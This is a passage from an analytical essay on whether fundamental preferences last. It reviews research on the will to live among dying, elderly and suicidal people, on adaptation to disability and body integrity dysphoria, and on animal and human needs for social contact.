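| Course of the will to live | Canada | Portugal and Spain |
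|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 58% | 54% |
| Moderate throughout | 11% | 17% |
| Low throughout | 3% | 4% |
| Falling | 18% | 22% |
| Rising | 10% | 3% |

Even this close to death, more than half of the patients in both studies kept a strong will to live, and about a fifth lost some or all of it. The Iberian figures may make patients' will to live look steadier than it was. Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings, so someone who wanted to live on Monday, didn't on Tuesday and did again on Wednesday would count as having a moderate will to live throughout. Patients also missed nearly a third of their daily ratings, and they may have been more likely to miss them on their worst days.

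### Trading time for health

A patient who gives a low rating may have stopped wanting to live, or she may only dislike her present life. Researchers can distinguish these a little better by asking how much time she would give up for better health. In a time trade-off, a person compares a year in her present health with a shorter period in excellent health. If she finds 9 months in excellent health as good as 12 months in her present health, her present health has a utility of 9/12, or 0.75.

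Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, asked 414 patients how many months in excellent health would be as good as a year in their present health. The average answer was 9.7 months, a utility of 0.81. Only 30.7% described their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 68.6% would give up no more than a month of the year for excellent health. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.28, so patients' ratings of their quality of life explained about 8% of the variation in how much time they would trade.

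This doesn't necessarily show that they wanted life itself. A woman with bad lungs may refuse to give up two months of life for better health because she wants to spend that time with her husband, which she can do while ill. The question is about trading time for health, which is only one of the things a life contains.

At the other extreme, 6% of the patients preferred two weeks or less of excellent health to a year in their current health. Some may have longed to be well, even briefly, while others may have wanted to die soon and chosen the shortest time offered.

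Tsevat and colleagues asked the survivors again a year later and found them willing to trade slightly less time than before. The difference in utility was 0.04, or about two weeks in a year. Nobody knows how the patients who died in the meantime would have answered.

Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times, in *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, that adaptation might explain why patients would give up so little. People get used to illnesses and disabilities they once thought they could not endure. His group had earlier asked patients with HIV or AIDS similar questions, and their answers stayed much the same as the disease progressed.

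Adaptation affects how we should interpret people's statements about when they would rather be dead. CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death* reports that a large proportion of patients surveyed by University of Pennsylvania researchers rated incontinence, confinement to bed, constant confusion or dependence on a breathing machine as no better than death. Suppose a man says this about incontinence, becomes incontinent, and finds that he still wants to live. He has corrected a mistaken belief about what such a life would be like, and his wish to live remains, as the robustness claim predicts. Other people make the same mistake on a patient's behalf. In the study by Tsevat and colleagues, a fifth of the relatives and others who would decide for a patient underestimated the utility of the patient's present health by at least 0.25, or three months in a year.

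### Very old people

The wish to live is less dependable among centenarians. In *To Live or Die*, Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) asked 121 Portuguese centenarians what age they would like to reach and whether they longed for death. Of these, 31.4% wanted to live longer, 30.6% did not, and 38% took no clear position, mostly because they left the matter to God.

Those who wanted to live longer often mentioned their families, and one hoped to see a grandson graduate. Only three gave enjoyment of life as a reason. Those who felt they had lived long enough spoke of tedium, uselessness, loneliness and a loss of meaning. Good health and having someone to confide in were more common among those who wanted to live longer.

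Araújo and colleagues did not follow the same people over time, so their results can't show how many people had lost the wish to live. Presumably most of the 30.6% had wanted to live when they were fifty. But someone who doesn't want to reach 105 may still be glad to be alive today.

The answers suggest that for many centenarians the wish to live depends on what life contains. Such a derived wish could still be very durable, because being alive is a means to almost everything else. Suppose a woman has ten separate reasons for living, and each has a 30% chance of disappearing over the next ten years. If the losses are independent, the chance that she will lose all ten is about six in a million. If she has only two reasons left, the chance of losing both is 9%. The true risk is higher, because one illness can take away several reasons at once. Even so, the wish to live could last for most of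 a life without being fundamental, and fail when few reasons remain, which is when it does seem to fail.

In *I live my own life*, Ruedin, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured the will to live and the wish to die separately among 119 residents of eight Swiss nursing homes, whose average age was 88. On scales from 0 to 10, the average will to live was 7.0 and the average wish to die was 3.3. The correlation between them was −0.58, but it should be close to −1, allowing for some error in the ratings, if wishing to die were simply the absence of a will to live. Eleven of the 117 residents who rated both scored each at 4 or more.

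One resident, a woman of 76, said that her wish to die was stronger than her wish to live until she thought about her son, who gave her a reason to live. A man of 92 said that he no longer had the will to live and that the wish to die "creeps in slowly". Her wish to live seems to have been there all along, but he may really have lost his.

### After a suicidal crisis

In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a study of 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves, in some cases decades earlier. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

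*Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues, 2022) combined 41 studies of people who had survived an attempt. It estimated that 2.8% had died by suicide within one year, 5.6% within five years and 7.4% within ten. More than nine in ten had not died by suicide a decade later, which suggests that many suicidal crises are temporary.

A suicidal crisis can be dangerous even if it is temporary. The first-year rate of 2.8% is 2,800 in 100,000, while the annual suicide rate in Switzerland is about 12 in 100,000, according to *Longitudinal Development of Reasons for Living and Dying With Suicide Attempters* (Gysin-Maillart, Jansen and colleagues, 2022). *Risk of suicide attempt repetition after an index attempt* (De la Torre Luque, Pernau and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 110 studies of nearly 250,000 people and found that about one in five made another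 attempt. Psychotherapy reduced the odds of another attempt by about 62%.

Low death rates also don't show that the survivors wanted to live, since someone can wish to be dead for years without acting on it. Briggs, Ward and Kenny (2021), in *The ‘Wish to Die’ in later life*, avoided this problem by asking 8,174 Irish people aged 50 or over whether they had felt in the last month that they would rather be dead. At first, 279 said yes. Two years after first saying yes, 72% of those interviewed again said no. Depression had become much less common among people who lost the wish to die, but had hardly changed among those who kept it. Loneliness followed the same pattern.

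But a quarter of the people who no longer reported a wish to die at the first follow-up reported it again within the next four years. The question also covered only one month about every two years, so people may have wished for death in between.

*Understanding death wishes in later life* (Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen, 2026) describes a Dutch survey of 1,794 people aged 58 to 98. Of these, 18.7% had wished to die at some time in their lives, but only 2.2% had done so in the past week.

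### Whether the wish has gone or something outweighs it

A person who no longer wants to live may have lost her fundamental preference for living, or she may still have it but pain, isolation or hopelessness outweighs it. Only losing the preference would count against the claim that such preferences are robust. Someone could want to die while still preferring life to death, all else equal, just as the patient with the infected limb chose amputation while still preferring an intact body.

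Let *v* be the strength of that preference and *c* be how bad her suffering is. She wants to live as long as *v* is greater than *c*. Suppose *v* is 40 and *c* is 10. If *c* rises to 60, she will want to die although *v* is still 40. If *v* falls to 0 instead, she will want to die although her suffering is no worse. When someone marks their will to live on a line from none to complete, the mark may reflect only the difference between *v* and *c*, so we can't tell from a falling mark which has changed.

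Some evidence suggests that the preference for survival usually remains. Gysin-Maillart and colleagues asked 120 people who had recently attempted suicide to list up to five reasons for living and up to five for dying, and repeated the exercise over two years. At the start, nearly all gave at least one reason for living, and the average was 3.55. Two years later the average was 3.21, which was not a significant change. Reasons for dying fell from 1.90 to 1.04 among those who had only an assessment and their usual treatment, and from 2.32 to 0.51 among those who also had a short course of therapy. If the wish to live had vanished and then come back, the number of reasons for living should have been low at first and then risen.

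However, these people wrote their first lists after the attempt and with a therapist's help, so the lists may not describe how they felt during the crisis. Counting the reasons also gives the same weight to a daughter and a favourite television programme. A reason such as "I want to be there for my daughter", an example from *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, is about something in the person's life.

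Many suicidal people seem torn during the crisis itself. The same paper cites a survey in which 94% of suicidal respondents said they had debated with themselves whether to live or die. *Wishes to die at the end of life*, an interview study of people with four kinds of terminal decline, found that wishes to live and to die coexisted, even close to death. In *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die*, a patient with constant pain had told his wife that life was not worth continuing if the pain did not go away. Presumably he would have wanted to live if the pain had gone away.

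Other cases look more like the will to live disappearing than being outweighed. In the Dutch survey, 1.2% of people had a diminished will to live in the past week but no wish to die. If they did not want to escape from anything, it is hard to see what was outweighing their will to live. Depression doesn't explain every case. Oude Voshaar and Marijnissen report that only three of 31 older Dutch people who wished to die had a history of recurrent depression. In *Persons suffering from severe and persistent mental illness*, a study of psychiatric patients with persistent death wishes, most patients said their wish to live or die had not changed, though a few no longer wished to die.

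Some people may never have wanted to live. *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness* compared 217 people whose persistent wish to die had begun at some point in their lives with 50 who said they had always had it. If those 50 were remembering correctly, their cases are evidence against the idea that everyone wants to live, but not against the idea that people who want to live continue to want it.

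A researcher could try to separate the two readings by asking a suicidal person whether she would want to live if her pain stopped. But hopeless people may be unable to imagine this, and their answers may reflect their mood. It would be better to relieve the pain and see whether she then wants to live, as she should if pain was outweighing her wish to live. If the wish had gone, she should be comfortable but indifferent to living.

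Partial relief could be more informative. Suppose treatment reduces her suffering from 60 to 30. She will want to live, despite still suffering, if *v* is still 40, but she will still want to die if *v* is 0. Many of the hospital patients over 80 were like the first case, since they thought poorly of their present lives but wouldn't give up much time. Researchers would have to observe the same thing in people who had recently wanted to die.

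Even this would not be conclusive, because a preference can disappear and come back. A wish to live might depend on the state of the body, as the attraction to salt did in Robinson and Berridge's rats. It could then be entirely absent one day and return the next, when the pain eased. Signs of the wish during the crisis, such as the internal debate that so many suicidal people describe, are therefore better evidence that it persisted. The evidence suggests that in most temporary crises the wish to live is outweighed rather than lost, though what remains often seems to be love for particular people, not a preference for existence itself.

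### Whether animals prefer to go on living

A mouse that runs from a cat is avoiding danger, but it need not have a preference about whether it continues to exist. Natural selection favours animals that fear predators and heights, whether or not they have any idea of death. A cow that breaks out of a slaughterhouse may want to live, or only to get away from the noise and smell.

Failing to avoid a danger is no better evidence. A mouse that eats poisoned bait might want very much to stay alive but not know that the bait is poisonous. The experiments that separate a rat's desires from its beliefs don't help either, because a rat can't experience death and then act on what it has learned.

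Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* sets out an argument that most animals could not have a preference about continued life. To want to go on living, the argument goes, a person has to be self-conscious enough to understand that she exists now and would exist in the future if she lived. Chickens and cows are said to be aware of what they experience, but not of themselves as beings with a future, so they can't want to have one.

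Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, replies that many animals do understand that they are alive and fight hard for their lives. It also considers this irrelevant, because an animal can have an interest in living without wanting to stay alive. A calf with good years ahead of her may lose something by dying, whatever she wants. This may be right about harm, but an interest that doesn't depend on a preference can't support the robustness claim, which is about preferences.

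One could reply instead that a preference doesn't require a concept of the thing preferred. Tomasik's mouse wants its pain to stop without thinking that it wants this, so perhaps it can also want to live without thinking about its future. But the mouse feels its pain and calms down when the pain stops. It never feels the difference between being alive and being dead, so it is less clear what would make any of its preferences a preference for living.

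The reply is more convincing if the animal wants something in the future. A cow trying to get back to her calf wants something she can have only if she stays alive, and she can want it without thinking of herself as existing tomorrow. The philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire categorical if it gives someone a reason to go on living, such as a wish to see one's child grow up. A wish for pain relief isn't categorical, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. Christopher Belshaw argues that death is bad only for beings with categorical desires and that animals don't have any. *Categorical Desires and the Badness of Animal Death* (2017) disputes this view.

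If the cow has a categorical desire to be with her calf, death would prevent her from getting what she wants. But it doesn't follow that survival is one of her fundamental preferences, since she wants to survive for its own sake only if survival matters to her apart from the calf. She also need not have a derived preference for survival, because that would require her to believe that she must stay alive to reach the calf. She could run from every danger she recognised for twenty years and still have no preference about survival that could persist or change.

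## Bodily integrity

Someone who wants bodily integrity may want her body to be undamaged and in working order, or she may want nobody to do anything to it without her consent. When a surgeon removes a man's inflamed appendix at his request, the man loses a body part but keeps control over his body, as did the patient who chose to have her infected limb amputated. If the man refuses the operation and the surgeon sedates him and does it anyway, the man may end up healthier, but the surgeon has taken that control away.

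People might still want control only because they want an intact body, since surgeons who don't ask might be more likely to do harm. But suppose a woman wakes from a knee operation to find that the surgeon has also removed a mole from her back, leaving no scar. She never liked the mole and would have agreed if he had asked. If she is still angry, she isn't objecting to damage.

People can change their minds about what they agree to and still care just as much about being asked. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* discusses locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but can't speak or move, except that they can usually move their eyes up and down. In a survey it cites, 35.8% of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were in this condition, and 38.9% were unsure. A woman who says at forty that she would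 want treatment withdrawn might want it continued at fifty, after a year of being locked in, and she could want the decision to be hers both times. Surveys of patients mostly ask how they feel and which treatments they want, not how much they care about who decides, so they are better evidence about whether the preference for an intact body lasts than about whether the preference for making the decision does.

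### Happiness after injury

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. The paradox is that most outsiders would expect such lives to be bad.

*A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) covers an extreme case, locked-in syndrome. Of the 168 members of a French patients' association who were sent questionnaires, 91 (54%) replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to analyse. These 65 rated their lives on a scale from −5, for the worst period they had ever had, to +5, for the best period before they became locked in. Forty-seven (72%) gave a rating of 0 or more, which counted as happy, and their median was +3. The other 18 (28%) had a median of −4. Only four (7%) of the 59 who answered a question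 about euthanasia wanted it.

The true proportion of happy patients may be lower. If everyone who didn't reply or gave incomplete answers was unhappy, only 28% of the 168 were happy. This is unlikely, but the respondents left out of the analysis did report more pain. Patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, and some may not have wanted to tell that person they were miserable. Euthanasia was illegal in France, and 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Even among the happy patients, only half wanted it.

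Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, avoided part of this problem by following the same people for six years. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% of the 39 patients reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their initial level of disability did not predict their final quality of life. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a later review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), also notes that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives assume.

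Not everyone adapts to disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites evidence that becoming disabled leads to a long-term decline in well-being for some people, and that the decline tends to be steeper for those disabled early or late in life than in between.

### Wanting the old body back

A happy patient may still want a working body. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 patients with kidney failure to 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. The patients spent about three hours on dialysis three times a week. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer and recorded their mood when prompted at random times. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could be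 due to chance.

Yet Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, cite earlier research in which many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years to have normal kidneys. They also describe asking patients with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, to imagine that they had ten years left. These patients' moods were similar to other people's, but the median patient would have given up 18 months of that time to have a normal bowel again.

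So people can get used to losing a bodily function and still want it back, though perhaps only because they think it would make them happier. Loewenstein and Ubel tested something close to this with an exercise in which people recalled good and bad events in their lives and considered whether their feelings about them had faded. The exercise raised the quality of life people expected to have if they became paraplegic or lost a leg below the knee. But in a further experiment, it had no significant effect on how much time they would give up, or what risk of death they would take, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain.

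This is some of the best evidence for the robustness claim, because new information changed people's beliefs about life with a disability without noticeably changing how much they wanted to avoid disability. It also suggests that people want a working body for more than feeling good, though they may still want it as a means to something else. Loewenstein and Ubel suggest that people care about what they are able to do, even if losing an ability doesn't affect their mood. A man on dialysis may want working kidneys so that he can spend a month in the mountains. If surgeons could give him an artificial kidney that did everything a real one does, he would probably stop wishing for the real one. Many people seem to care more about having a body that works than about keeping all its original parts, and even the wish for a working body may derive from what it lets them do.

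### Why patients and healthy people disagree

There are three common explanations of why patients rate life with their condition more highly than healthy people do. A patient's preferences may have changed, so that she no longer minds being unable to run. She may have been wrong about what the condition would be like. Or she may use the rating scale differently, so that 70 out of 100 now means "good for someone in my state". Only the second explanation clearly fits the claim that basic preferences are more robust than beliefs about how to satisfy them, because a belief has changed and the preference has not. If she has stopped caring about running, that counts against the claim, at least if she once wanted to run for its own sake. If she has only changed how she uses the scale, her ratings are not evidence either way.

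Researchers often call the change a "response shift", but the usual definition covers both changes in values and changes in how people use the scale. In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested whether patients use the scale differently. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 to 100, including dandruff, a hated boss, paraplegia and the two diseases. If patients were simply more generous with the numbers, they should have rated everything higher than healthy people did, but ranked their own disease in the same place.

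Patients rated and ranked their own disease more favourably than healthy people did, but rated the other conditions about the same as healthy people did. Healthy people gave their own lives an average of 82.7 and life with the lung disease 54.4, a gap of about 28 points. But patients who said their lung disease was like the one described gave their own lives 72.3, about ten points below the healthy people. The disease seemed to make life worse, but by much less than healthy people thought.

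This makes it unlikely that patients use higher numbers for everything, but they could still be more lenient about their own disease, perhaps because they compare themselves with others who have it. People also differ in how they understand the question. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS who use feeding tubes, argues that Albrecht and Devlieger were wrong that patients weigh the good against the bad. When researchers ask about quality of life, these patients describe the good things they still have and treat their disabilities as facts of life. *It Must be Awful for Them* (2006) found that people distinguish less between mild and severe lung disease when they rate each alone than when they can compare it with others.

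The study by Lacey and colleagues can't easily separate a mistaken forecast from a changed preference, because either would lead patients to rank their own disease more favourably than healthy people do. If lung patients had come to care less about physical activity in general, they should also have rated other conditions that limit it, such as paraplegia, more favourably. Patients' average rating of all the conditions was no higher than healthy people's, which weakly suggests a mistaken forecast, although the average could hide a difference on the few conditions that restrict movement.

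Ratings of pain also suggest that forecasts matter. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain rated it as worse than other people did. The researchers had predicted this because they thought healthy people underestimate conditions with no obvious outward sign. If patients were generally cheerful or lenient, they would have rated pain as less bad than other people did.

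Bruno and colleagues suggest that locked-in patients' preferences do change. They think the happy patients may have reordered their values, while the unhappy ones can't let go of what mattered to them before. This remains a guess, because they did not measure anyone's values before and after the injury. To test it, researchers could ask people at risk of a disability which activities they expect to lose and how much they would mind losing each one, then ask them again if they become disabled. A man who minds losing his evening swim as much as he expected, but has lost fewer activities than he feared, made a wrong forecast, whereas a man who has lost the swim and no longer cares has changed his preference.

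### Former colostomy patients

Someone who has had a colostomy and then recovered should know what it was like. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients thought life with a colostomy was much worse than current patients did, and valued it about as low as the public did. A comparison in *Systematic review of health state utility values* puts the gap between former and current patients at 0.20 on a scale where full health is 1. In a time trade-off, this would mean that former patients would give up two more years in every ten than current patients would to avoid a colostomy.

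Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients don't accurately remember living with a colostomy and rely instead on a theory of how it must have affected them. If so, people can return to a mistaken belief after experience has corrected it, while still wanting a working bowel. But it is also possible that patients care less about normal bowel function while they lack it and more once they have it again, in which case their preference has changed twice.

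Another possibility is that former patients remember correctly. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 people after a colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. The operation was potentially reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30. Over six months, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group. It fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group, though that fall could have been due to chance. The groups had similar symptoms, and whether surgeons can reverse the operation depends mostly on anatomy. Only 45 people returned the last survey, so the result is tentative. But former patients necessarily had reversible colostomies, and if they spent those months waiting for the reversal, they may really have had a worse time than many current patients.

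*Happily Hopeless* also raises a problem for the robustness claim. People who learned that they would never have normal bowel function again became more satisfied, perhaps partly because they wanted it less. If so, learning what was possible changed a preference. They may instead have wanted it as much as before but stopped thinking about it. Asking both groups how much time they would give up for a normal bowel, soon after surgery and again six months later, would help show which happened.

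### People who want to lose a limb

Some people do not want an intact body. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes body integrity dysphoria, an "intense and persistent desire to become physically disabled in a significant way". Some people with the condition want to lose a leg, and others want to be paralysed or blind. *Body Integrity Dysphoria (BID)* gives a rough estimate of one case in ten thousand people.

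People who want a healthy limb amputated aren't mistaken about the limb. As Kasten (2023) explains in *The Girl Who Wants to Get Rid of Her Left Leg*, they can feel, use and move it, but can't accept that it is part of them. *Limb Amputations in Fixed Dystonia* contrasts them with people who seek amputation because a limb causes chronic pain. An effective painkiller would presumably satisfy someone whose leg hurts, but it wouldn't help someone whose unwanted leg is healthy and painless.

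Body integrity dysphoria is a counterexample to the claim that everyone has a fundamental preference for an undamaged body, though not to the claim that nearly everyone does. It isn't evidence that basic preferences fail to persist, because the wish to be disabled is also very durable. This is partly due to the official definition, which requires a persistent desire that began by early adolescence and so excludes anyone whose wish soon faded. But the wish often grows stronger with age. *The hidden side of body integrity dysphoria* notes that it sometimes becomes worse between the ages of 30 and 50, when some people try to amputate the limb themselves.

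A defender of a universal preference can redescribe the wish for amputation as a wish for a body that feels like one's own. Perhaps everyone wants such a body, and most people can have one by keeping all their limbs. *ICD-11 Diagnosis of Body Integrity Dysphoria* reports that doctors first saw the wish for amputation as sexual but now think people want it to restore their bodily identity. Blom, Hennekam and Denys (2012), in *Body Integrity Identity Disorder*, describe a mismatch between the physical body and the person's mental image of it. This redescription isn't trivial, because it predicts that the wish for amputation would end if a treatment made the unwanted limb feel like part of the body. But it replaces the preference for an undamaged body with a different preference.

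Such a person can also care about control. A man who has wanted to lose his left leg since he was eight could still be furious if a surgeon removed it without asking him.

### Lame chickens and painkillers

Animals can't tell us whether they want an intact body or only want to avoid pain. Danbury (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, trained lame and healthy chickens to tell apart two differently coloured feeds, one containing a painkiller, and then let them choose. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamer they were, the larger its share of their diet. *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* found that the same drug cut the time lame birds took to cross an obstacle course from about 34 seconds to 18. Healthy birds took about 11 seconds with or without it.

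*Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* criticizes the feeding experiment because birds varied in how much they ate and the severity of a bird's lameness could change during the study. Still, the two experiments together make it likely that lameness hurts and that chickens will choose food that relieves the pain.

Choosing a painkiller doesn't show that a chicken minds having a damaged leg. The drug makes walking easier without necessarily repairing the leg, so a bird that cared only about pain would choose it just as readily. In *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens*, Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008) found that hens with about a third of their beaks missing ate no more of the drug than hens with whole beaks. This doesn't show that the trimmed hens were indifferent to the loss, because the drug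 may not work on pain from cut nerves and would not have restored their beaks.

The chickens' choices therefore fit the view that animals avoid injury only because it hurts, but that view is harder to defend for people. The dialysis patients studied by Riis and colleagues reported about as little pain as the healthy people, so pain is unlikely to be the main reason other dialysis patients would give up years of life for working kidneys. An experimenter could look for something similar in chickens by relieving a lame bird's pain and seeing whether she would work for a treatment that repaired her leg. The bird would first have to learn what the treatment did, and even then she might want it only to reach the feeder sooner.

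## Social interaction

Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, argue that people want company for its own sake as well as for food, protection and help with their children. They propose that everyone has a drive to form and keep at least a few lasting, caring relationships, and that this drive has two parts, frequent pleasant contact and a stable bond. A waiter who chats with strangers all day but has no close relationships has only the contact. In studies they cite, couples who lived apart for work had the bond and valued their marriages, but missed the small talk.

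### What makes a motive fundamental

Baumeister and Leary set nine criteria for a fundamental motive. It should operate in almost any circumstances, affect people's feelings and direct their thinking. People's health or adjustment should suffer if they can't satisfy it. They should pursue it until they have enough, and accept substitute ways of satisfying it. It should also exist in everyone, not derive from another motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and help to explain history and society as well as individual minds.

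Only one of these criteria, that the motive not derive from another, matches what "fundamental" means in the robustness claim. A derived preference could meet most of the others. For example, nearly everyone wants money, thinks about it a lot and suffers without it, but most people want it for what it buys. None of the criteria requires the motive to last for a person's whole life.

Baumeister and Leary admit that this criterion has the least support, because it is hard to collect evidence that a motive doesn't derive from another. Their best evidence is probably that babies become attached to the people who look after them long before they can speak or work out what they stand to gain. Practical benefits also don't seem to explain some adult friendships well. Forty years after the Second World War, the American veterans with the strongest ties were those who had been through heavy combat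 together and lost comrades.

Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, restate the argument that the need to belong probably evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. This doesn't make the wish for company a derived preference, because the reason a desire evolved need not be the reason a person has it. For example, sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but couples who use contraception still have it.

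### Hunger for company

Baumeister and Leary expected people with enough relationships to lose interest in forming more. They cite experiments in which praise improved children's performance at a task, especially if the children had just spent a short time alone. But praise made no difference if an interviewer had just praised them at length. These children seemed to have had enough approval for the moment.

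Neuroscientists call this kind of regulation social homeostasis. In this model, the brain works like a thermostat. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* describes a detector that senses changes in the amount or quality of an animal's company. Another system compares this with a target, and if there is a shortage, the animal looks for company.

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) compared isolation with fasting in 40 healthy adults who had plenty of friends. Each participant spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day they went without food for ten hours, and on a third they lived as usual. Each evening they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers.

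After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than they had that morning. Their craving for company averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after the fast, and varied more from person to person. People who craved food strongly after fasting also tended to crave company strongly after isolation. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* similarly found that people wanted contact more with each hour alone, though the effect of fasting on hunger was almost twice as large as the effect of isolation on loneliness.

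The scans are harder to interpret. The part of the midbrain that responded most to rewards and novelty responded more strongly to pictures of social activities after isolation than after fasting, and more strongly to pictures of food after fasting than after isolation. But neither response was significantly stronger than on the ordinary day. The main difference was a weaker response to food after isolation and to social activities after fasting. Isolation may therefore have reduced the midbrain's response to food instead of increasing its response to company, even though people said they craved company more than on the ordinary day.

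In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice for up to five days, then put them back together for ten minutes. In all six strains, the mice spent more time together the longer they had been alone, though some strains reacted much more strongly than others. After five days apart, an hour together was enough to make up for the separation.

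Liu and colleagues found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, which also helps to control hunger and thirst. One group was active while a mouse was alone, and the other when it was back with its sister. The researchers used light to switch these neurons on and off. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided places where these neurons were activated, which suggests that the activation was unpleasant. Suppressing the same neurons made isolated mice less sociable at the reunion. Activating the reunion neurons also made them less sociable, as if they had already had enough company.

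Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider for three days were as eager for contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Touch mattered more than sound and smell. In the strain that reacted most strongly to isolation, running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth made isolated mice less eager for contact, but running through a bare tunnel did not.

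Touch may be how a mouse's brain detects company, so soft cloth may partly register as company. These mice may therefore want company rather than touch itself, just as people who dull their hunger by drinking water want food rather than a full stomach. If the mice wanted other mice only as a source of soft touch, unlimited cloth should eventually remove their interest in other mice.

### The desire and the target

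Suppose a woman's target is four hours of company a day. In a simple model, her desire for company at any moment is the difference between the target and what she has had:

desire = target − company so far today

If she spends Saturday alone, her desire is four by the evening. A four-hour lunch with her sister on Sunday reduces it to zero. If we call this momentary desire her preference, it disappeared over lunch and was much less robust than her belief that her sister is good company. But her preference stayed the same all weekend if we define it as the target.

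The second description seems better, since we don't think that people stop caring about food every time they finish dinner. It also isn't trivial, because we can check whether the target has changed. If it fell to one hour, the woman would want to leave the lunch after an hour, week after week. A defender of the robustness claim can therefore accept that the desire for company comes and goes, but has to show that the target lasts.

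Some evidence suggests that long isolation changes more than an animal's momentary desire for contact. In Liu and colleagues' mice, eagerness for contact stopped growing after five days. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal studies, reports that isolation lasting from an hour to a week has similar effects, but that isolation of at least two weeks has different effects, which get worse with time. It suggests that animals may at some point shift from sociable to antisocial behaviour. If an isolated animal still avoided others after weeks back in a group, its target level of contact would probably have fallen.

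Tomova and colleagues may have found a similar effect in people. Participants who were lonelier in general craved company less after the day alone, and their midbrains responded less to pictures of it. Perhaps years of loneliness had lowered their target. But they might always have had a low target, or an unresponsive reward system that led them to make fewer close friends. Their midbrains also responded less to food on the ordinary day, which supports the idea of an unresponsive reward system. Anxiety could also explain their weaker responses to company if it made them expect company to go badly. In that case, their beliefs would differ from other people's, but their basic preference might not.

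### How much a rat will pay

Animals can't rate their cravings out of 100. In a 1990 paper, the zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins argued that we can measure how much something matters to an animal by how hard it will work to get it, for example by how many times it will press a lever.

*Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022) included a small test of this kind. Some rats lived in groups and others had lived alone for at least two weeks. They could press a lever to meet another rat, which had also been living either in a group or alone. Each meeting required one press at first and two later. The table gives the average number of meetings in a half-hour session, with eight rats in each row.

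| Rat pressing the lever | Rat it could meet | Meetings at one press | Meetings at two presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived alone | Lived in a group | 16.5 | 17.3 |
| Lived alone | Lived alone | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Lived in a group | Lived in a group | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Lived in a group | Lived alone | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Isolated rats worked for more meetings than rats that already had company, as social homeostasis predicts. Doubling the effort required for each meeting never halved the number of meetings, so demand was inelastic in every row, like the heroin user's in Stigler and Becker's theory. But when the effort doubled, isolated rats kept up their number of meetings only if the partner had been living in a group. Perhaps rats that have been alone for weeks are poor company. If so, the isolated rats would have wanted company equally in both cases, but learned that isolated partners didn't provide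 much of it.

These tests required little effort, and a rat has little else to do in a bare chamber. A harder test is to offer the rat something else it wants. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and his colleagues gave rats one lever that delivered a dose of a drug and another that opened a door to a companion. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats chose the companion more than 90% of the time, even if they had been taking methamphetamine for many days and behaved like addicts. The result didn't depend on the rats' sex or housing, the drug, or the dose.

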